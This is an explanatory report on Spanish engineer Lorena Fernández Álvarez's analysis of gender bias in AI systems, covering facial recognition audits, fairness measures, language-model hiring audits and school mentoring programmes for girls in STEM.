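# Lorena Fernández Álvarez's remedies for gender bias in algorithms

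## Who Fernández is and how she explains gender bias in algorithms

Lorena Fernández Álvarez, born in 1982, is a Spanish computer engineer who studies gender bias in artificial intelligence (AI). She directs digital communication at the University of Deusto in Bilbao and heads the university's AI commission. According to Fordham University's short biography *Lorena Fernández Álvarez*, she also belongs to the European Commission's Gendered Innovations expert group, co-wrote a book that explains AI to general readers, and speaks weekly on "Hoy por Hoy Bilbao", a Cadena SER radio programme. According to Raccefyn's *Lorena Fernández Álvarez*, she has done the radio work since 2009 and mentors schoolchildren in Inspira STEAM, a programme that brings women scientists into classrooms. With Pablo Garaizar and Iñigo Maestro she created Nobel Run, which Azkuna Zentroa's *Fernández, Lorena (1982- )*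 describes as a board game that questions gender stereotypes in science.

Fernández argues that AI systems take on gender bias from their data and from the people who build them, and that developers should check for it before a system is put into use. She argued this in most detail in 2020 and 2021, before chatbots were widely used, and repeated the main points in 2026.

### The diagnosis

In February 2026 Fernández spoke to the Basque Parliament's industry committee, which was examining the shortage of women in technology. She told its members that AI systems are not neutral, according to the University of Deusto's *Deusto shares its expert insight with the Basque Parliament* (2026). They "feed" on human data and decisions, she said, and end up automating exclusion if nobody monitors them with inclusion in mind. Data and decisions can go wrong independently. A team with excellent data, for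 example, can still build a system for the wrong purpose. Automated bias can also affect more people than a prejudiced recruiter could, because a company can run one model over every application it receives.

She closed by comparing developing technology to taking a photograph, because someone chooses the angle, the lighting and "what is left out of the frame". People tend to see a photograph as a plain record of what was in front of the camera, and they trust a computed score in the same way, although someone made choices before either was produced.

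The comparison is imperfect because a photographer knows that there is a frame, whereas many of Fernández's own examples concern people who never noticed that they were choosing. In *¿Puede la tecnología ser machista?*, a book chapter arguing emphatically that technology can be sexist, Fernández Álvarez (2021) describes how, until 2011, snowploughs in the Swedish town of Karlskoga cleared the main roads first and the pavements and cycle lanes last. That order suited people who drove straight to work, but employed women used public transport more than employed men (18% against 14%) and more often stopped at a school or a shop on the way. After a gender audit, the authorities reversed the order. Swedish hospitals had been recording three times as many injuries from snow and ice among pedestrians as among people in cars, so the change also saved money on health care. Fernández writes that the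 planners had taken their own way of travelling as the standard, without intending to exclude women.

An algorithm has gender bias when it systematically treats or represents people differently according to gender, to the disadvantage of some. One wrong answer about one woman is an error, and it becomes evidence of bias when such errors fall mostly on women. Sex is a set of biological traits, and gender is the social norms, roles and identities that people attach to them. The Karlskoga snow plan, which involved no algorithm, overlooked gender because it didn't consider who takes the children to school. Crash tests overlooked sex differences. Fernández notes that the dummy the car industry uses most is modelled on a male body, 175 cm tall and weighing 75.5 kg. Intersectional bias falls on people who belong to two or more groups at once, such as darker-skinned women, and separate checks on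 women and on darker-skinned people can greatly understate it.

### Where bias enters

Most of the systems Fernández discusses use machine learning. Developers collect examples, called training data, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match those examples as closely as possible, so the developers do not write the rules themselves. They then measure how well the model works on a test set, made up of examples they kept out of training. People make choices at every stage, and bias can enter through the data, its labels, the features the model uses, the goal it optimises and the way people use the result.

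The data are the most familiar source of bias. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", so a translation into English has to add a gender. Google Translate, which had learned from existing translations, produced "she is a cook" and "he is an engineer". In 2020 Google began to show both versions for some languages, but this doesn't tell us whether the model itself has changed. A less visible case is CoNLL-2003, a collection of news texts in which researchers marked the names of people, places and organisations by hand to train programs to find names in new texts. More than 2,500 papers cite it. Nobody discovered until 2020 that it contains five times as many men's names as women's, and that systems built on it miss women's names more often. It is not known how many products inherited this fault over those 17 years.

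Labels reflect the judgement of whoever attached them. Fernández Álvarez reports the scores that a Google tool for detecting "toxic" comments gave four sentences in 2017. "I am a man" scored 20%, "I am a woman" 41%, "I am a black woman" 85% and "I am a black lesbian woman" 87%. She attributes this to the comments that people had collected by hand as examples of insults, most of which contained these words. The model had associated the words themselves with abuse. Four sentences are only a demonstration, but the scores show why intersectional bias needs its own check. Adding "black" more than doubled the score for "woman", which a comparison of women with men would not have revealed.

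A feature is any piece of information that the model takes as input. Leaving out gender is not enough to prevent bias, because some features are proxies, meaning that they stand in for another. Most single parents are women, so a hiring or lending model that takes "single parent" as an input can treat women differently without receiving a person's gender.

Bias at the stage of use depends on the people who receive the output. *El duro camino de las mujeres en la ciencia*, by Fernández Álvarez, Castañeda Sepúlveda and Cortés Vela, is a conversation that took place in June 2021, judging by the events Fernández mentions. In it she stresses automation bias, the tendency to favour a suggestion because a machine made it. She says people have accepted the idea that an algorithm decides more objectively than a person because it consists of mathematics. A recruiter who believes this will not correct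 a skewed ranking, and the skew then enters the hiring records, from which a later model may learn.

### How a model exaggerates what it learns

The training goal can make a model more biased than its data. Developers usually train a model to be right as often as possible on average. Suppose women are the cooks in 67 of every 100 training images, and a new image gives no clue to the cook's gender. A model that always answers "woman" will be right 67% of the time. A model that matches the true proportion, by answering "woman" at random in 67% of such cases, will be right only about 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). Training therefore favours the model that always answers "woman", which labels male cooks as women when the evidence of their gender is weak.

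Zhao and colleagues measured this effect in 2017. Gendered Innovations' *Facial Recognition*, the online version of a case study that Fernández drafted, reports their finding that the training images showed women cooking 33% more often than men, and that the trained model widened the disparity to 68%. Both figures are percentage-point gaps between women's and men's shares of the cooking images. Women were therefore about 67% of the cooks in the training data and about 84% in the model's output, while men's share fell from 33% to 16%. In her own chapter, Fernández writes, without citing a source, that women appear in 77% of the cooking photographs in the main image banks, which matches neither the training data nor the model's output in Zhao and colleagues' work.

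A person's apparent gender can also affect which object a program identifies. Fernández describes an experiment by Bikolabs, a laboratory in Navarre, whose staff took photographs of women holding a drill and used FaceApp to give them a man's features. An image-recognition program detected the drill when the face looked like a man's, but a cleaning cloth when it looked like a woman's. Fernández does not give the number of images, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

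Recent research has found a similar problem across the stages of hiring. In November 2026, SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) summarised a PNAS study of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which candidates now use to write CVs and employers use to screen them. The researchers found that gender bias accumulated from the drafting of the CV to the shortlist and affected both candidates' ratings and the salaries the models recommended, so checking only one stage would understate the total bias.

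### The facial recognition case study

Fernández's most technical contribution is a chapter on facial recognition in "Gendered Innovations 2", a policy review that the European Commission published in November 2020. Londa Schiebinger of Stanford University chaired the group of 24 experts who wrote the review. Fernández drafted the chapter and helped design the review's method for analysing gender in machine learning, according to the University of Deusto's *Lorena Fernández participates in the European Commission report* (2020). The chapter's figures come from studies from 2012 to 2019, so they do not describe the face systems on sale today.

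The chapter distinguishes several tasks that people lump together in everyday speech. Face detection finds a face in an image. Attribute classification assigns it a property such as gender or age. Verification checks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks, and identification searches a database for a match. Detection comes first, so if the software fails to detect a person's face, it cannot perform the other tasks.

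Joy Buolamwini, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran into such a failure herself. Fernández recounts that Buolamwini was building a mirror that would recognise the user's face and dress it with clothes or accessories, but the leading commercial software did not recognise her face. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru later tested gender classification in products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in a study called Gender Shades (2018). They assembled 1,270 images of people from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted them by gender and skin shade. They chose skin shade over race because racial categories differ between cultures.

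Error rates reached about 35% for darker-skinned women, 12% for darker-skinned men and 7% for lighter-skinned women, and stayed under 1% for lighter-skinned men. The study is persuasive mainly because it reports these groups separately. On a test set of 70% lighter-skinned men, 20% lighter-skinned women and 5% each of darker-skinned men and women, the same error rates would average about 4%, and a vendor could have advertised 96% accuracy in good faith.

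Gender Shades established that the gap existed, and it had a practical effect, since a later retest found that all three companies had improved. It did not establish the cause, which Gendered Innovations attributes to training data with too few darker-skinned women. This is plausible, but outsiders who test a commercial product see only its answers, not its training data. *How Computers See Gender*, by Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, summarises work by Muthukumar and colleagues, who tried to isolate the reason for the errors and pointed to the structure of lips, eyes and cheeks as a main predictor of the gender that a system assigns.

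Makeup is an example of an overlooked feature. It reduced the accuracy of commercial and academic facial recognition methods by up to 76%, partly because public face databases did not record whether a person was wearing any. More women than men wear makeup, partly to meet social expectations of femininity, so the failure affects women more even though the software contains no rule about them. The chapter mentions a proposal to train systems on paired images of the same person with and without makeup, while accounting for differences in how cultures use it.

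Facial recognition can fail to identify transgender people after hormone therapy, which redistributes facial fat and alters the shape and texture of the face, so an old photograph may no longer match. In 2018 a transgender Uber driver had to travel two hours to a company office because the app's selfie check could not confirm the driver's identity.

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested classification rather than matching. They gathered 2,450 portraits from Instagram whose owners had stated their own gender in a hashtag, and compared these statements with the output of commercial services. The case study gives the averages for four of them, from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft:

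| Gender in the person's own hashtag | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| Woman | 98.3% |
| Man | 97.6% |
| Trans woman | 87.3% |
| Trans man | 70.5% |
| Agender, genderqueer or non-binary | 0% |

Unlike the other numbers, the zero in the last row results from the services' list of labels, which somebody chose before training began. The list had no category for these people, so more training images could not have produced any correct answers.

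Os Keyes, who reviewed the academic research on automatic gender recognition in 2018 and found that it ignored transgender people, objects to adding more transgender faces to the training data to raise the rates for trans women and trans men. Developers would have to collect images from a community that has good reason to be wary, and doing so could put people at risk. For these reasons, the case study proposes that the system focus on the region around the eyes, which transition alters less than other parts of the face. Mahalingam and colleagues found in 2014 that software could match images from before and after transition more reliably using that region than using the full face.

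This is a reasonable answer for the Uber driver, whose problem was verification, but it only partly answers Keyes's objection. Developers would still need some images of people in transition to check that the method works. According to Scheuerman and colleagues, Keyes also warned that sorting people into two genders by machine can reinforce their marginalisation. The same objection applies to a system that sorts people by their eyes alone.

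### Four causes and four remedies

People found nearly all of these faults by accident, after the systems were running. According to Fernández, Schiebinger noticed the problem in Google Translate after giving interviews in Spain, when she ran the published versions through the program and it referred to her as "he". Fernández wants people to look for such faults earlier. Asked in 2021 what should change, she called for diversity in the data, in the teams and among the companies that dominate the field, for care in choosing models, and for a gender perspective from the moment a project is conceived. She also wanted governments to regulate, because she did not trust companies to police themselves. In Fernández Álvarez and colleagues' conversation, she cites as evidence Google's dismissal of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, both AI ethics researchers, within three months.

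Fernández proposes four remedies, each for a different cause of bias. Sex and gender analysis means asking at every stage of a project how sex and gender affect its aims, data, model and use. It addresses decisions that nobody examined, such as the order in which snowploughs clear roads or a list with only two genders. Dataset audits address skewed and badly labelled training data by checking who is in a dataset, how its makers collected and labelled it, and what bias it contains. Diverse development teams address needs that a less diverse team may overlook. Fernández says the all-male team behind the modern seat belt did not consider that a driver might be pregnant. Bringing more women into science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) would address the shortage of women for such teams to hire.

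## Sex and gender analysis in design, and audits of data and models

Fernández helped design a procedure for machine learning that combines sex and gender analysis with dataset audits. Gendered Innovations' *Analyzing Gender and Intersectionality in Machine Learning* sets it out as a list of questions. Developers start with the system's purpose, check the data, test the model and consider what happens once people use it. The list has no scoring or pass mark, so its effect depends on what a team does with the answers.

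Suppose an engineering company with few female technicians wants software that ranks job applications and passes the best ones to a recruiter. It plans to train a model on its past applications and its managers' decisions about them.

### The aims of the system

The team first asks who set the project's priorities, who will benefit and whom the system may leave out or put at risk. In answering, the team could notice that the software ranks only people who apply. If the job advertisement discourages women from applying, even a fair ranking will hardly change the workforce, and rewriting the advertisement would be cheaper than building a model.

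The team must also decide what the model should predict. To identify "a good technician", the company needs something it can count, such as years of service without a break. That choice would penalise everyone who took parental leave. Gendered Innovations describes a similar mistake in health care, where a program can use the past cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they need. If hospitals have spent less on one racial group, its members will look healthier than they are. More data of the same kind would not help, because the records, though accurate, measure spending rather than need.

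### The data, and what remains after deleting gender

Every training set should come with a record of how people collected and labelled it, and a summary of the gender, sex, ethnicity, age and location of the people in it. If crowdworkers labelled the data, the record should also describe those workers and their instructions. The experts warn that a word's meaning can depend on the speaker, as when members of a group proudly use a term that others use as an insult. A team that had considered this might have caught the fault in Google's "toxic" comment detector.

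The engineering company can easily count the women in its files, but balancing the numbers of women and men will not be enough. If managers used to reject capable women, adding more of those women's applications gives the model more unfair rejections to learn from.

Next the team asks whether the model should use gender at all. Doing so may be reasonable for advertising clothes, but not for advertising jobs, which people of every gender should see equally. Deleting the gender column still leaves proxies for gender in the data.

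At a hypothetical employer, 200 equally able people applied in past years, half of them men and half women, and managers hired 50 of the men and 30 of the women. Ten of the men and 40 of the women had taken a career break, which the managers ignored. They hired 17 of the 50 applicants with a break (12 women and 5 men), or 34%, and 63 of the 150 without one (18 women and 45 men), or 42%. A model trained on these decisions without gender data will therefore learn to score applicants with career breaks lower.

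A single proxy carries over only part of the bias. In this example, the model would rate women 2.4 percentage points lower than men on average, compared with a 20-point gap in the managers' decisions. But a CV also contains schools, hobbies, former employers and turns of phrase. The better these features together predict gender, the more of the 20-point gap the model reproduces. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, whose work appears in Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, concluded that hiding gender in a CV is nearly impossible, because gender shows in how people talk, where they work and what they study. They also asked ChatGPT to rate CVs, and identified parenthood as a proxy.

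Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, at the Autonomous University of Madrid, proposed a more thorough method than deleting the gender column. Their framework reduces the gender information a recruitment system learns from text. Some of this information may also be relevant to the job, so removing it can make the ranking less accurate. Even if the company keeps gender information out of the model, it needs a separate record of applicants' gender to check how the model treats women.

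### Choosing a fairness measure

To test the model, the team needs a fairness measure, a formula that defines equal treatment of groups. Several exist, and the same system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the engineering company, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. In each group, the software passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

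| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 8 | 14 |
| All who pass | 56 | 38 |
| Share of those passing who are qualified | 86% | 63% |

The error rates are equal, so a qualified woman has the same chance of passing as a qualified man. But the selection rates are 56% for men and 38% for women. Precision, the share of selected people who are qualified, is also unequal, which could harm even the women who pass. A recruiter who finds that more than a third of the shortlisted women are unqualified may start to doubt all of them.

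Better programming cannot remove this conflict unless it removes the errors. The odds that a selected person is qualified equal the odds before screening multiplied by the ratio of the pass rate for qualified people to the pass rate for unqualified people. That ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, for both groups. The odds before screening are 60 to 40 (1.5) for men and 30 to 70 (about 0.43) for women, so multiplying both by 4 leaves them unequal, at 6 and about 1.7. These odds correspond to probabilities of 86% for men and 63% for women.

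Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that if two groups contain different shares of qualified people, a screen that lets through some qualified and some unqualified applicants cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision across the groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), where the only exceptions are perfect prediction and groups with equal shares. When the shares differ, a screen can have both equal error rates and equal selection rates only if it passes qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless for telling them apart.

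Equalising any of the other quantities involves a trade-off. To raise women's precision to 86% while still passing 24 qualified women, the company could pass only 4 of the 70 unqualified women, or about 6%, while still passing 20% of the unqualified men. To select 56 women, it would have to include at least 26 who are unqualified.

The Gendered Innovations experts advise developers to formulate an appropriate measure where the law or social norms are clear. They do not say which measure suits recruitment or discuss the conflict between measures, so the company's managers still have to decide who should bear the errors and whether to trust the label "qualified". If that label is based on ratings by managers who undervalued women, error rates and precision will reflect the same prejudice. Selection rates do not depend on anyone's judgement of who is qualified, which is one argument for checking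 them too.

### Testing smaller groups and correcting the model

Intersectional bias also occurs in hiring software. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports on a study of five leading language models that favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. The Gendered Innovations experts recommend measuring performance for each subgroup to catch such cases, but the results are less reliable for small subgroups. If a subgroup has only ten qualified applicants, one more rejection changes its error rate by ten percentage points, and the engineering company could easily mistake chance for bias.

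Before training a model, developers can alter the data, for example by giving less weight to decisions they consider unfair. During training, they can add a fairness measure to the model's goal to penalise unequal treatment of groups. Afterwards, they can adjust the model's output, for instance by setting different pass marks for women and men. Different pass marks are the easiest correction to introduce, but they openly treat applicants differently by gender. For rankings, researchers have developed methods that keep a minimum share of a disadvantaged group among the top candidates. All these corrections require choosing a fairness measure, and a correction that satisfies one measure may worsen the result on another.

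### What happens in use

A model that passes its tests can still produce unequal results once it interacts with people and other software. Gendered Innovations gives the example of a program that bids for advertising space. Even if the program ignores gender completely, it will show its advertisement mostly to men if competitors pay extra to reach women, because it will lose those auctions. The engineering company could lose female applicants this way before its software ranked any CVs.

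If the company raises women's scores to offset a known bias, a recruiter who prefers men may cancel the adjustment, and one who already compensates for the bias may correct for it twice. The team has to examine the final decisions as well as the scores to detect either problem.

A deeper objection is that an accurate and balanced system can still serve an unjust purpose. Face recognition that works equally well on everyone also lets police track members of a mistreated minority more effectively. The Gendered Innovations experts concede that a system that meets a fairness measure "could still be used in unjust ways" on people who are already marginalised. Some authorities and companies have responded by restricting the use of face recognition instead of improving its accuracy. According to Gendered Innovations, San Francisco banned its local agencies from using it, France and Sweden prohibited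 it in schools, and Amazon stopped police from using its software during the protests of 2020.

Under this procedure, a team that asks whom a system puts at risk may conclude that it should not build it. A team whose employer is paying for the system will rarely reach that conclusion. The experts seem to recognise this, because they call on policy makers to require a civil rights assessment before any biometric programme starts.

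### What the face recognition audits changed

Gender Shades was a model audit, a test of a finished system that compares its results across groups. The Gendered Innovations case study discusses the Gender Shades images under training datasets, and its summary says the commercial systems improved "using this new dataset". This is misleading, because Buolamwini and Gebru used the images as a test set. The audit exposed a gap in products the companies had already trained, and only the companies could repair it. Training on those images would have spoiled the test, since a model can learn particular faces and still fail on new ones.

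In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the IBM, Face++ and Microsoft products and found that all three had become more accurate on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate for them had fallen below 2%. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered. Gendered Innovations reports that the accuracy gap between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was 31 percentage points for Amazon and 23 for Kairos.

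The companies that had not been publicly criticized still had large gaps, so criticism may have prompted the improvements, but a comparison of only five companies is at most suggestive. The three original companies also knew what kind of test to expect, so they may have improved more on images like those in Gender Shades than on faces in general.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs larger tests than Gender Shades, but they measure how well software matches faces, not how well it classifies gender. A vendor can close the gap in one task without closing it in the other. In NIST's 2019 evaluation, Black women had the highest false match rate of any group, according to Gendered Innovations. A false match means the software identifies two different people as the same person, which in a police search could make an innocent woman a suspect. Vendors have had seven years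 to change their products since then, so this result may not describe current software.

### An audit of language models in hiring

Instead of training a model, the engineering company might ask a commercial language model to assess the CVs. *Automating inequality?*, a PNAS study published on 16 November 2026, tested what happens when applicants and employers both use such models. Elass (2024) had registered the plan for the experiment with colleagues at Bocconi University in Milan, in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Registering a plan makes it harder for researchers to pick the most striking result afterwards. The plan was to tell a model that a job seeker was a woman, a man, or neither, and to have models write and then screen the CVs.

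Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the six models: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. They wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the US labour market, or 60 per model for each occupation.

The models described women more often than men as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, qualities that rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender and trained a separate program to guess the gender of the person each CV described. It was right 81% of the time, because the models had added proxies for gender that no applicant had supplied.

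When the models scored the candidates, the average difference between women and men was close to zero because opposite biases cancelled out. Women scored about 2.7% lower in occupations where they hold at most 10% of the jobs, and had an advantage of about the same size in occupations where they hold more than 80%. The researchers also found that changing only the stated gender on a CV could change its score, so the wording of the CVs did not explain the whole gap.

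Even a 2.7% gap can decide who gets through, because many candidates score close to the cut-off. In a simulated first screening, women's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's in occupations with under 10% women. The models also recommended salaries 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially wide pay gaps, the difference reached about $186.

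Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España, over seven times the gap the instruction was supposed to close. Antipov adds that this happened in every kind of occupation, including those where women already had the advantage. Detailed information about education and experience made the CVs more alike, but the bias in scoring persisted.

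The results also depended on how the candidate's gender was indicated. When a first name replaced an explicit statement of gender, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with wide pay gaps, while GPT 5.4 did the opposite. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that the experiment used English text and invented applicants, so it cannot show how many real women have lost a job.

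The split by occupation helps to explain why earlier audits disagreed. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured women. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), who tested automated CV screening with synthetic data, concluded that fairness assessments must be specific to their context. Method also affects results. In *Fragile preferences*, a paper on how the order of options affects language models, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of direct comparisons between a woman and a man, but it chose whichever candidate was in its preferred position in 92.8% of them. An auditor who always listed the man first would mostly have measured the effect of the order.

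### Auditing a model trained on much of the web

The dataset audits Fernández recommends suit data that people can inspect. The engineering company can find out who is in its own files and which managers made the decisions. Nobody can do this for much of the web, where most writers leave no record of their gender. A company that rents a language model also usually cannot see the model's training data.

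Even a complete audit of the web text would miss bias that enters later. After a model has learned from this text, developers train it further to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, a step they call alignment. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that alignment, which developers use partly to correct bias, caused the slight preference for women in their results. Wang, Shen and Thaler studied 29 models across 177 occupations in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), and concluded that alignment makes these characteristics count for more.

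The web also changes as people publish what models write. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which biased output becomes training data for the next model. For example, an applicant who posts a CV like those in the PNAS study online could add another description of a woman as helpful and friendly to the text from which a later model may learn.

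Dataset audits remain useful for the smaller datasets around a language model, such as the examples developers use in later training, an employer's own records and the test sets. For the language model itself, the engineering company has to rely on model audits. It can submit CVs that differ only in gender, vary their order, and check both the writing and the scoring. It would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, told SMC España that auditors should examine each occupation separately, because a system that is biased in individual occupations would pass an audit of averages.

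## Diverse teams and more women in computing

According to the University of Deusto, Fernández told the Basque Parliament's committee that the shortage of women in development teams is not only a workplace gap but also an ethical and operational risk that makes digital tools less reliable. The workplace gap would matter even if men wrote flawless software, because it keeps women out of influential jobs. The claim about risk needs more support. More girls have to choose STEM, more women have to stay in it and gain authority, mixed teams have to notice problems that other teams miss, and companies have to change their products in response. If any of these steps fails, hiring more women may make the industry fairer without making its algorithms less biased.

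### Women in AI jobs

Women made up 22% of AI professionals worldwide and held fewer than 14% of senior executive posts in AI, according to Interface's *AI's Missing Link* (2024), which draws on data about nearly 1.6 million people. If companies formed teams of five at random from a workforce that was 22% women, about 29% of the teams would have no women (0.78⁵).

Whether the gender gap in AI is narrowing depends on who counts as an AI professional. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) uses data from September 2025, gathered from public professional profiles and job advertisements, and distinguishes three groups: people who only know about AI, software and data specialists, and AI researchers and engineers. Across the EU, the more specialised the role, the fewer women hold it. Women's share of Europe's AI engineers and developers is falling, and in Germany, where the AI workforce is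 growing, the gender gap widened by four percentage points. By contrast, the World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025) cites LinkedIn data in which the gender gap in AI talent narrowed in 74 of 75 economies between 2018 and 2025. Both findings can be true, since many women may be adding AI skills to their profiles while men take most of the new engineering jobs, and the engineers matter more for bias in algorithms.

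Fewer than one in five information and communications technology (ICT) specialists in the EU are women. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform notes that this share has barely moved in a decade. In Spain, women were 56% of university students in 2019–20 but only 25% of engineering students, according to *The Impact of Female Role Models Leading a Group Mentoring Program* (2022), an evaluation of a Deusto schools programme.

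### The leaky pipeline

Researchers call the loss of women at successive career stages the "leaky pipeline". Fernández places the earliest leak in primary school, where girls begin to lose confidence. *Inspira STEAM* (Guenaga Gómez and Fernández Álvarez, 2020) cites an experiment in which children heard about a very clever person and guessed whether it was a man or a woman. At age five, boys and girls chose their own gender about 75% of the time. From age six, the figures were 65% for boys and 48% for girls.

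Other leaks include a lack of role models and low expectations among parents and teachers. Fernández has her own term, "glass corridors", for the influences that steer girls and boys towards certain subjects while they believe they are choosing freely. She insists that the fault lies in the society around the girls, not in the girls themselves.

Spanish university records support her on this point. In 2017–18, women in engineering and architecture passed 71.9% of the credits they enrolled for, against 66% for men, and 19.8% of women dropped out in the first year, against 26.6% of men. Spain therefore seems to lose its female engineers before they enrol and after they graduate, rather than during their degrees.

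McKinsey's *Women in tech and AI in Europe* found no link across EU countries between women's share of STEM graduates and their share of the workforce, although the metaphor suggests that if more girls enter at one end, more women will come out at the other. Between 2022 and 2025, women's STEM graduation rates rose while their share of tech roles fell. This is the best evidence for the old objection that recruitment campaigns achieve little if workplaces drive women out. Suppose a company hires 100 women and 100 men, and ten years later half of the men but only a quarter of the women are still there. Men will then hold two-thirds of the experienced posts. However, McKinsey's figures do not show why women are missing from tech jobs, and some may never have applied.

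Employers can also lose women after hiring them. Guenaga Gómez and Fernández Álvarez report an internal analysis at Hewlett-Packard in which women applied for promotion only when they met every listed requirement, while men applied when they met 60%. Their source is a Forbes article, so the numbers may not be reliable. If the pattern is real, a company could list only the requirements it needs, which would be quicker than raising girls' confidence.

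### Inspira STEAM

Fernández has put much of her own effort into encouraging girls towards technology while they are still at school. Inspira STEAM, which Deusto's engineering faculty launched in 2016, sends science and technology professionals into schools to hold six one-hour sessions with pupils aged 10 to 12. The sessions take place during school time, so they also reach children whose families would not have signed them up. The pupils discuss stereotypes, technical professions and the history of women in science. Girls and boys usually meet separately for the four middle sessions, and the girls always have a female mentor.

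Fernández has mentored at her former secondary school. She thinks ordinary professionals make better role models than geniuses, because a girl should not have to believe she is brilliant before she considers engineering. The profession looks so odd to the pupils that some have asked her whether she has any friends.

By June 2026, 3,226 women and 384 men had volunteered and worked with more than 54,000 pupils in 550 schools, according to the University of Deusto's *Celebration of 10 years of success of the Inspira STEAM programme* (2026). Every year, schools ask for more sessions than the volunteers can cover. In the Basque Country, the number of female mentors fell from 250 in 2019–20 to 126 a year later, during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 176 by 2024–25. Fernández dislikes the reliance on unpaid work, which leaves women with the work of correcting a problem they did not create.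 She has pressed companies to let staff mentor during paid hours, and more than 50 organisations have signed a commitment to make it easier for their staff to take part.

It is hard to tell whether the programme works. Guenaga Gómez and Fernández Álvarez surveyed pupils after the 2018–19 sessions. Girls rated women's potential as scientists or technologists at 3.8 out of 4, but their own at only 2.82. The survey had no earlier measurement or comparison group, so it cannot show what the sessions changed. The researchers acknowledge that they did not run an experiment.

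They interpret the difference between the two scores as a confidence gap. A later survey makes this less certain. In Inspira STEAM's *Informe de resultados de la edición 2024-2025 en Euskadi* (2025), girls rated girls' potential at 4.75 and their own at 3.41, but boys rated their own at just 3.55, only 0.14 points higher than the girls. For any 12-year-old, saying "I could be a good scientist" is a much stronger claim than agreeing that girls can be good scientists. Teachers in the same survey said that some boys resisted the subject of equality, and one teacher saw girls gaining confidence but little change in the boys.

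The 2022 evaluation is the most rigorous of the three. It covered ten schools in the Basque Country, Madrid and Barcelona, where some classes took the programme immediately and a control group took it later. Of about 600 pupils, 303 correctly completed one pair of before-and-after questionnaires and 344 completed another. The schools chose which classes went first instead of assigning them at random, and the evaluators had designed the programme themselves.

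Attitudes to technology improved by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale among participants and by 0.01 in the control group. Among girls who took part, they improved by 0.33. Pupils could also name more women in science and technology. The sessions did not significantly change gender stereotypes or confidence in mathematics.

The results for career plans are less encouraging than the paper's conclusion, which describes the impact as greater among girls:

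| Change in pupils' stated career choices | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Boys in the programme: jobs outside STEM | 59.5% | 52.5% |
| Girls in the programme: jobs outside STEM | 73.8% | 72.6% |
| Girls in the programme: STEM jobs with few women | 10.5% | 11.1% |

A programme meant to interest girls in technology seems to have changed boys' plans more than girls'. For STEM jobs with few women, such as computing and engineering, the rise among girls in the programme was 0.6 points, compared with 1.3 points among girls in the control group, who had not yet had any sessions. With so few pupils, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

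All three evaluations measure attitudes and aspirations, not careers. The pupils of 2016–17 are now about 20 to 22, so Deusto could ask them what they studied. In a similar follow-up elsewhere, Price, Tai and La Nguyen (2025) found that young people who had worked as peer mentors in a museum programme were 3.23 times more likely than non-participants to pursue a STEM degree, according to a summary in Afterschool Alliance's *Afterschool STEM Quarterly Research Review* (2025). But teenagers who join such a programme may well have already liked science. Inspira STEAM would largely avoid this problem because it takes whole classes.

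Even if mentoring succeeded completely, its results would come too late for the AI systems now in use, because a 12-year-old who meets a mentor this year will finish a four-year degree in about 2036.

### From the team to the product

Fernández next argues that a more diverse team builds a less biased product. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested part of this claim with about 400 machine learning engineers, 29% of them women. Most were attending a university training course and the rest were freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. The researchers ran the programs on 20,000 people whose real scores they knew, and also on applications that were identical except for gender.

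The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The control group received training data with a realistic flaw, an unrepresentative sample of people, and a second group received data without the flaw. The other two groups received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of them also received a short, plain guide to correcting unrepresentative samples.

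| What differed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Better training data | Less bias; a third of the benefit arose because engineers worked harder and responded more to incentives |
| A reminder about bias | More accurate predictions, mainly through less random scatter rather than less bias |
| The reminder and technical guidance | Less bias among engineers who understood the guidance, but most did not follow it and did worse than those with only the reminder |
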